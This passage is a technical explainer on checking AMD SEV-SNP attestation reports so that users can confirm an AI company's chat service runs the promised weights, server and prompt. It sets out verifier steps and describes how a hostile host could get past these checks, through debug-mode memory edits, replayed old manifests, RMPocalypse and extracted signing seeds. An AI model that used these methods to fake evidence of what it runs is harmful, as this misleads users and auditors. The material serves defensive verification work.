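A user who obtained a quote at 14:00 and kept the connection open would not know about an adapter that arrived at 14:10. The server can close all connections whenever it extends the register, so users have to request a new quote before they continue. If the server can't change the prompt after launch, users only need to check it once, at the start of the connection.

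For this reason the company would do better to record only what has to change. It can bind the weights and the server program through HOST_DATA, with no way to replace them in a running guest, and reserve the PCR for the prompt and the retrieval index. The log then stays short, and users or their auditors need to read only new prompts and index releases.

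## What must a verifier check, and when does the evidence fail?

Suppose a user's client program is about to send a question to the example company's chat service. The company runs one guest image and puts the manifest's hash in HOST_DATA. The client sends a random number, and the server replies with an attestation report, AMD's certificates and the manifest. The client then works through these steps and stops at the first failure:

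| Step | What the client checks | What it accepts in the example | What could get past a client that skips the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signature and certificates | An unbroken chain from AMD's root key to the report | A file that the company wrote itself, with any value in any field |
| 2 | Firmware versions | Versions that fix the known flaws | A report from a machine whose host can alter guests or forge reports |
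| 3 | Guest policy | Debugging and migration agents both off | The genuine guest, with a prompt that the host changed through debugging commands |
| 4 | Privilege level | 0 | A report that the host requested, or that less privileged software in the guest requested |
| 5 | MEASUREMENT | One of the 12 launch digests for the current image | Any program at all, with the expected hash in HOST_DATA |
| 6 | HOST_DATA | The SHA-256 hash of the manifest | A guest running a different manifest from the one the client received |
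| 7 | REPORT_DATA | A hash of the client's random number and the server's public key | An old report, or a report about another machine |
| 8 | The manifest's entries | Version 7, with the expected weights, server, settings and prompt | An honest commitment to a cheaper model |

Step 5 has to pass before step 6 means anything, because anyone with an AMD server can write the expected hash into HOST_DATA.

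For step 7, the client and the guest need to agree on a format, such as SHA-512(n ‖ k), where n is the random number and k is the hash of the server's public key. The client must then confirm that its own connection uses that key. *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), an article from the cloud provider kvant, warns that Kubernetes setups often decrypt traffic at a gateway in front of the guest, where the machine's administrators can read it. Comparing keys lets a client detect the gateway, but an ordinary web browser won't detect it because it accepts any valid certificate for the site.

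### The signing-key chain

Three levels of keys connect a report to AMD. The AMD Root Key (ARK) signs a certificate for the AMD Signing Key (ASK), and each processor family has its own ASK. The ASK signs a certificate for the key that signs reports, normally the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The AMD Secure Processor derives the VCEK from a secret fused into the chip and from the firmware's version numbers, so each chip has a different VCEK for each set of firmware versions.

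Asad and colleagues describe the check, which for the example client would run as follows:

1. It reads the chip's identifier, the processor family and the reported firmware versions from the report, and obtains the matching certificates from AMD's key server or from the company.
2. It compares the ARK with a copy built into the client.
3. It checks that the ARK signed the ASK's certificate, and that the ASK signed the VCEK's.
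4. It checks that the VCEK's certificate contains the same chip identifier and firmware versions as the report.
5. It consults AMD's list of revoked certificates.
6. It uses the VCEK to check the signature on the report's first 672 bytes, which include every field in the table above.

The built-in copy of the ARK matters because the company could generate its own root key, use it to create a complete certificate chain, and sign a false report with the last key in that chain. Every signature would verify, and only the comparison with AMD's real root key would fail.

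The host can also tell the firmware not to sign reports, in which case the signature field contains zeros. AMD provides this setting so that the host can stop guests from using the chip's key. A client must treat an unsigned report as invalid, even if every other field is correct.

Cloud providers can use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) instead of the VCEK. AMD derives the VLEK from a seed it keeps for that provider, and the certificate doesn't identify the individual chip. A VLEK signature is equally good evidence of genuine AMD hardware.

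### Firmware versions and fixes

The report contains four sets of version numbers for the platform's trusted computing base (TCB), meaning the firmware and microcode that SEV-SNP relies on:

| Field | Which versions it records |
|---|---|
| CURRENT_TCB | Those running now |
| REPORTED_TCB | Those from which the firmware derived the signing key |
| COMMITTED_TCB | The oldest to which the host can return |
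| LAUNCH_TCB | Those running when the guest started |

The host can set REPORTED_TCB below CURRENT_TCB, but not above the installed versions. A lower value gives customers time to download certificates after an update. The host can also install new firmware provisionally and go back to the old version until it commits to the new one. While an update is provisional, the signing key uses no version above the committed one, so a REPORTED_TCB that meets the verifier's minimum also rules out a later return to firmware below that minimum.

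The verifier also needs to check LAUNCH_TCB against a minimum. A host could launch the guest on firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to change the guest, and then update the firmware without stopping the guest. The next report would have an acceptable REPORTED_TCB, and only LAUNCH_TCB would show that the guest had started on the flawed version.

AMD publishes the minimum values in its security bulletins. For one flaw from late 2025, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives these:

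| Processors | Minimum version of the SNP firmware | Release date of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 29, and mitigation bit 4 | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

On the EPYC 7003, a machine with new firmware can still be vulnerable because the host must ask the firmware to apply some fixes, so checking the version number isn't enough. The two mitigation fields in version 5 of the report, LAUNCH_MIT_VECTOR and CURRENT_MIT_VECTOR, have one bit per fix. A client should look for the required bit in both, for the same reason that it checks LAUNCH_TCB. A client that understands only version 3 of the report can't make this check.

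Each bit's meaning depends on the particular bug, according to the Linux kernel mailing list's *[PATCH v5] crypto/ccp*, and AMD's bulletins are supposed to explain it. Linux kernel documentation (2026) describes two files on the host that list the supported and verified fixes. These files help an administrator, but a user has to rely on the signed report because the host could put anything in them.

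The minimums also keep rising. A February 2026 bulletin (AMD, 2026) lists further flaws that could let a privileged attacker damage the integrity of a guest's memory. A client still using its December list would accept machines without those fixes.

### Reading the guest policy

The guest policy is a 64-bit number with individual bits that allow or forbid features. Bit 17 is always set, and bit 16 allows the processor to run two threads on one core. If the company allows that and sets no minimum interface version, the policy is 0x30000. Allowing debugging also sets bit 19, which makes the policy 0xB0000.

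With debugging on, the host can use firmware commands to decrypt any 4 KB of the guest's memory or encrypt data into it. The host could launch the genuine image with the genuine manifest, wait until the startup program had checked the system prompt, and then overwrite the prompt in memory. It could also copy the private key for the server's encrypted connections and answer users from another machine. MEASUREMENT, HOST_DATA and REPORT_DATA would still have the expected values.

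Clients that also care about privacy can require bit 24, which makes the hardware hide even the encrypted contents of memory from the host. Asad and colleagues also recommend considering a newer setting, PAGE_SWAP_DISABLE, which blocks the commands the host uses to move guest pages. AMD added it because attackers could use those commands to infer what a guest was processing.

### Where the expected values come from

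As kvant points out, without reference values every correctly signed report would be equally acceptable, including one from a modified kernel. A user can calculate the launch digests independently if the image has a reproducible build. Otherwise the user needs a list of digests from someone else, such as the company or an auditor.

If the list comes from the company, the company could give one customer a special list that includes a different image. A public log, such as the one Tinfoil uses, makes this harder to hide, as long as clients accept only logged values and somebody reads the log.

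The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has been working on a common format for such lists called CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest). Glaze (2024), in *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report*, proposed how to use it for SEV-SNP. The main entries for the example workload would be:

| Entry | Fields of the report | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
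| 0 | MEASUREMENT and the policy's flags | The launch digest, with debugging off |
| 2 | Privilege level | 0 |
| 7 | REPORTED_TCB | A minimum or exact value |
| 8 | HOST_DATA, with the host's firmware version and platform settings | 5e0c…d2 |

REPORT_DATA has no entry because its value differs in every exchange. HOST_DATA appears as 32 plain bytes, with no indication that they are a hash or what was hashed, so the client still has to fetch the manifest and hash it. If HOST_DATA is all zeros, the draft lets the verifier's software leave it out of the evidence. A rule that compares the value only when it is present would then accept a guest with no commitment, so the rule has to treat a missing value as a failure.

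The draft also treats REPORTED_TCB as a single 64-bit number and allows a minimum for it. This is risky because the number combines several components that the host can update separately. In the draft's example, microcode version 209, SNP firmware 22 and bootloader 3 give 0xd116000000000003. If that were the minimum, a machine with microcode 210, SNP firmware 5 and the same bootloader would pass, because its value, 0xd205000000000003, is larger, even though its SNP firmware is 17 versions too old. A verifier should compare each component with its own minimum, as AMD's bulletins do. It must also identify the processor family, since newer processors arrange the components differently.

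Glaze's draft expired in April 2025. IETF (2024) has a revision from December 2024, but a company that adopted the format now would still be building on a draft. The format also leaves complex decisions to other software, such as accepting a particular manifest only with a particular image.

### Releasing the weights' key on a match

Trustee, the verification service for Confidential Containers, is one place to put such rules. Suppose the example company encrypts its weights and stores the key in Trustee. As kvant describes the process, the release works like this:

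1. The guest sends its evidence to Trustee's Key Broker Service and asks for the key.
2. The Attestation Service checks the signature, compares the measurements with stored reference values and applies an attestation policy, which determines whether the guest is trustworthy.
3. The Key Broker Service applies a resource policy, which determines what a trustworthy guest may have.
4. If both policies are satisfied, the guest receives the key.

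If the host launches a guest with the wrong manifest, the check fails and the guest gets no key, so it can't load the weights. This works even if no user notices the problem.

kvant gives the case of an administrator who edits a pod's init-data so as to run commands inside the container. The hash changes, Trustee withholds the secrets, and the container starts but has nothing to work with. In kvant's account this happens because the hash becomes part of the launch measurement. On SEV-SNP the hash is in HOST_DATA and the measurement stays the same, so a Trustee policy that compared only MEASUREMENT would release the key to the administrator's modified pod.

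Even if the company removes version 7 from Trustee's list, guests that already have the key can keep running that version until someone stops them.

kvant runs Trustee inside IBM Hyper Protect, a confidential computing system on IBM's LinuxONE mainframes, so that the cluster's administrators can't alter it. Whoever writes Trustee's policies and reference values can still approve any guest, so the article's description of the result as "something close to unbreakable" is too strong.

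### Old manifests

A host can deceive a client even if the hardware and every signature are sound. Suppose version 6 of the manifest had a faulty chat template, and the company withdrew it when it released version 7. A host then launches a new guest with version 6. The report is accurate, REPORT_DATA contains the client's fresh random number, and the company's old signature on the manifest is still valid. Checking the random number doesn't catch this, because it shows only that the guest is running now.

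To reject version 6, the client needs a minimum version number or an up-to-date list of hashes. Replacing the guests takes time, and clients have to accept both versions during the changeover. If the company needs two hours to update its servers and clients refresh their lists once a week, some clients may accept version 6 for about a week after it should have been gone.

An expiry date in the manifest limits how long it is valid, without needing a list. The client checks the date against its own clock, which the host doesn't control. But the company has to issue a new manifest and relaunch its guests before each deadline, even if nothing else has changed.

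### Two customers with identical evidence

Suppose two customers, A and B, use the same image and manifest. Their guests then have the same MEASUREMENT, HOST_DATA and policy. The host could send A's questions to B's guest, and A's client would accept the connection because B's guest has a valid report for its own key.

The model and prompt would be the ones A expected, so the danger comes from anything the guest received after launch. If B's guest has loaded B's document index, A will get answers based on B's documents. If B can set where its guest sends logs, B may receive A's conversations.

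Encrypted disks are at risk too, because the keys that guests derive from the chip's secret don't depend on a guest's random identifier. If A and B run identical guests on the same chip without ID blocks, both guests can derive the same disk key, so B's guest can read A's encrypted disk if the host gives it that disk.

The company can prevent this by giving each customer a separate manifest with the customer's name and the public key of whoever may configure the guest. Each customer's guest then has a different HOST_DATA value and disk key. B could still copy A's manifest, which isn't secret, and launch a guest with it. But that guest would accept instructions only from the holder of A's private key, so B couldn't control it.

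### Reports that the host requests

The host uses the command SNP_HV_REPORT_REQ to request its own reports about a guest. Courrege (2026), in *[PATCH v7 0/1] KVM*, proposed adding the command to Linux's virtual machine software. A cloud provider might use it to supply reports through its own interface when a guest is slow to respond, or to compare the host's reports with the guest's.

Such a report has a genuine signature and the guest's real MEASUREMENT and HOST_DATA, so it is useful for an inventory of what is running. It is much weaker evidence for a user. The request in an earlier version, Courrege, in *[PATCH] KVM*, specifies which key should sign and where to put the result, but has no field for a random number. Because REPORT_DATA contains only zeros, the user can't tell whether the report is recent or whether it describes the server that is answering. The report also doesn't show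 that the guest's software works, because the firmware only checks that the launch has finished.

A client that performs steps 4 and 7 will reject the report. The test in step 4 should be that the privilege level is exactly 0. The firmware sets the privilege level of a host-requested report to 0xffffffff, and a program that reads this as a signed number gets −1, which would pass a test for "at most 0".

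### What a formal analysis found about migration

In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) looked for deceptions that use only the firmware's documented commands. They modeled the interface mathematically from revision 1.55 of AMD's specification and used the theorem prover Tamarin to test nearly a hundred security properties. In the model, an attacker controls all messages but can't break the cryptography.

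Most of the properties hold, including the most important ones for secrecy and attestation. The others fail because messages between a guest and the AMD Secure Processor aren't tied to a particular machine. Since a guest can move between machines, this allows attacks that partly compromise the integrity of attestation reports. The researchers also found that AMD specifies the behaviour of migration agents so loosely that a cloud provider could make a verifier believe a guest was on up-to-date firmware when it wasn't.

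The researchers hadn't carried out the attacks on real hardware, because QEMU and KVM didn't fully support live migration of SEV-SNP guests at the time. A model server has little need to migrate, since the company can launch another one. Step 3 therefore rejects any policy that allows a migration agent (bit 18). A guest without an agent can still export itself, but only if its most privileged software requests the export, so whoever inspects the launch image should check that this software never does so.

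### Attacks on the hardware and firmware

The steps above assume that the AMD Secure Processor produces accurate reports and that the host can't change the guest's memory. Researchers have broken both assumptions on real machines.

MEASUREMENT and HOST_DATA tend to fail together because the firmware keeps both in the guest context, a page of the server's ordinary memory. SEV-SNP protects that page, like the guest's own pages, with the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records the owner of each page of memory. If an attack defeats this protection, the host may be able to obtain a report with false values, or the report may be accurate while the host changes the guest it describes. In the second case, comparing fields will not reveal the change.

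#### BadRAM

BadRAM is an aliasing attack, in which two addresses refer to the same memory. A host that can set this up may be able to access memory that the RMP is supposed to keep from it, so neither the launch digest nor HOST_DATA is reliable on an affected machine.

AMD responded by adding a check for memory aliases that the firmware runs when the machine starts. If the firmware finds none, it sets a bit called ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE in the report's platform information, and a client should require that bit. The bit shows only that the memory has passed this check since the last reset, so it doesn't rule out later changes to the memory hardware.

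#### RMPocalypse

Schlüter and Shinde (2025) found in *RMPocalypse* that the AMD Secure Processor didn't fully protect the RMP while setting it up, so a malicious hypervisor could corrupt it. They confirmed the flaw on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors (the EPYC 7003 to 9005 series). They used it to forge attestation, turn on debugging for guests whose policy forbade it, insert code into guests and restore old processor states. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers could extract a guest's secrets with a 100% success rate.

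With a forged attestation, an unpatched host could show the example client the right launch digest and manifest hash for a guest that ran something else. The debugging attack is just as serious, because the host could start the committed model and then change the prompt or the server.

Neither attack needs special equipment. AMD rated the flaw's severity 5.9 out of 10, but this understates the risk to attestation. Such scores are lower when an attacker needs administrator access, and a verifier has to assume that a hostile host has it.

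AMD reproduced the problem, attributed it to a race condition (a fault that depends on timing) and released fixes, according to MiTAC Computing's *SEV-SNP RMP Initialization Vulnerability* (2025). Schlüter and Shinde reported the problem on 3 February 2025, and AMD published its bulletin on 13 October. During those eight months, a client could have followed AMD's published advice exactly and still accepted a forged report. Since then, a client can exclude the flaw by requiring the fixed firmware in step 2.

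#### Attacks on the memory bus

Asad and colleagues cite two further attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which target the connection between the processor and its memory. An attacker needs physical possession of the running machine and specialised equipment. Such attacks can break a guest's confidentiality or integrity, so a report may pass every verification step while the machine's owner observes or changes what the guest is doing.

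Asad and colleagues argue that these results "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of SEV-SNP's threat model. That argument doesn't help users who want to check an AI company that owns its servers. AMD has begun to narrow the exclusion (the alias check is the main example), and it continues to cover attacks of this kind in its security bulletins. No field in the attestation report shows whether someone has attached equipment to the memory bus.

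Users can get some evidence about who has the machine. If the report is signed with a VLEK, the VLEK's certificate shows which cloud provider AMD issued the key to, and AMD encrypts the key separately for each chip that the provider enrols. A client could require a report signed with the VLEK of a provider that has no stake in the AI company. This works only if the provider enrols no machines housed in the AI company's building, and if the two companies don't collude.

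#### Extracted signing seeds

The most damaging result for a verifier is an attack on the EPYC 7003 series, the first processors with SEV-SNP. Asad and colleagues report that researchers used software alone to combine several firmware flaws and extract the secret seed from which a chip derives its signing key, the VCEK. Anyone with the seed can calculate the chip's VCEK for any firmware version and sign any report with it.

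Such a report would pass steps 1 to 7. The forger can fill in the expected launch digest and the manifest's hash, include the client's random number and any connection key, and claim the latest firmware with every fix active. No guest needs to be running. Requiring a minimum firmware version rules out RMPocalypse but doesn't help here, because the forger chooses the version numbers.

AMD patched the flaw that the researchers exploited. But a patch can't change a secret fused into the chip, so a seed extracted before the update remains usable. AMD could revoke the certificates of a chip it knows is compromised, which is one reason to check the revocation list. But an AI company that wanted to deceive its users would hide the extraction, and it could use one compromised chip to forge reports for its whole fleet. Users who want to check such a company should therefore reject all reports from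 the EPYC 7003 series.
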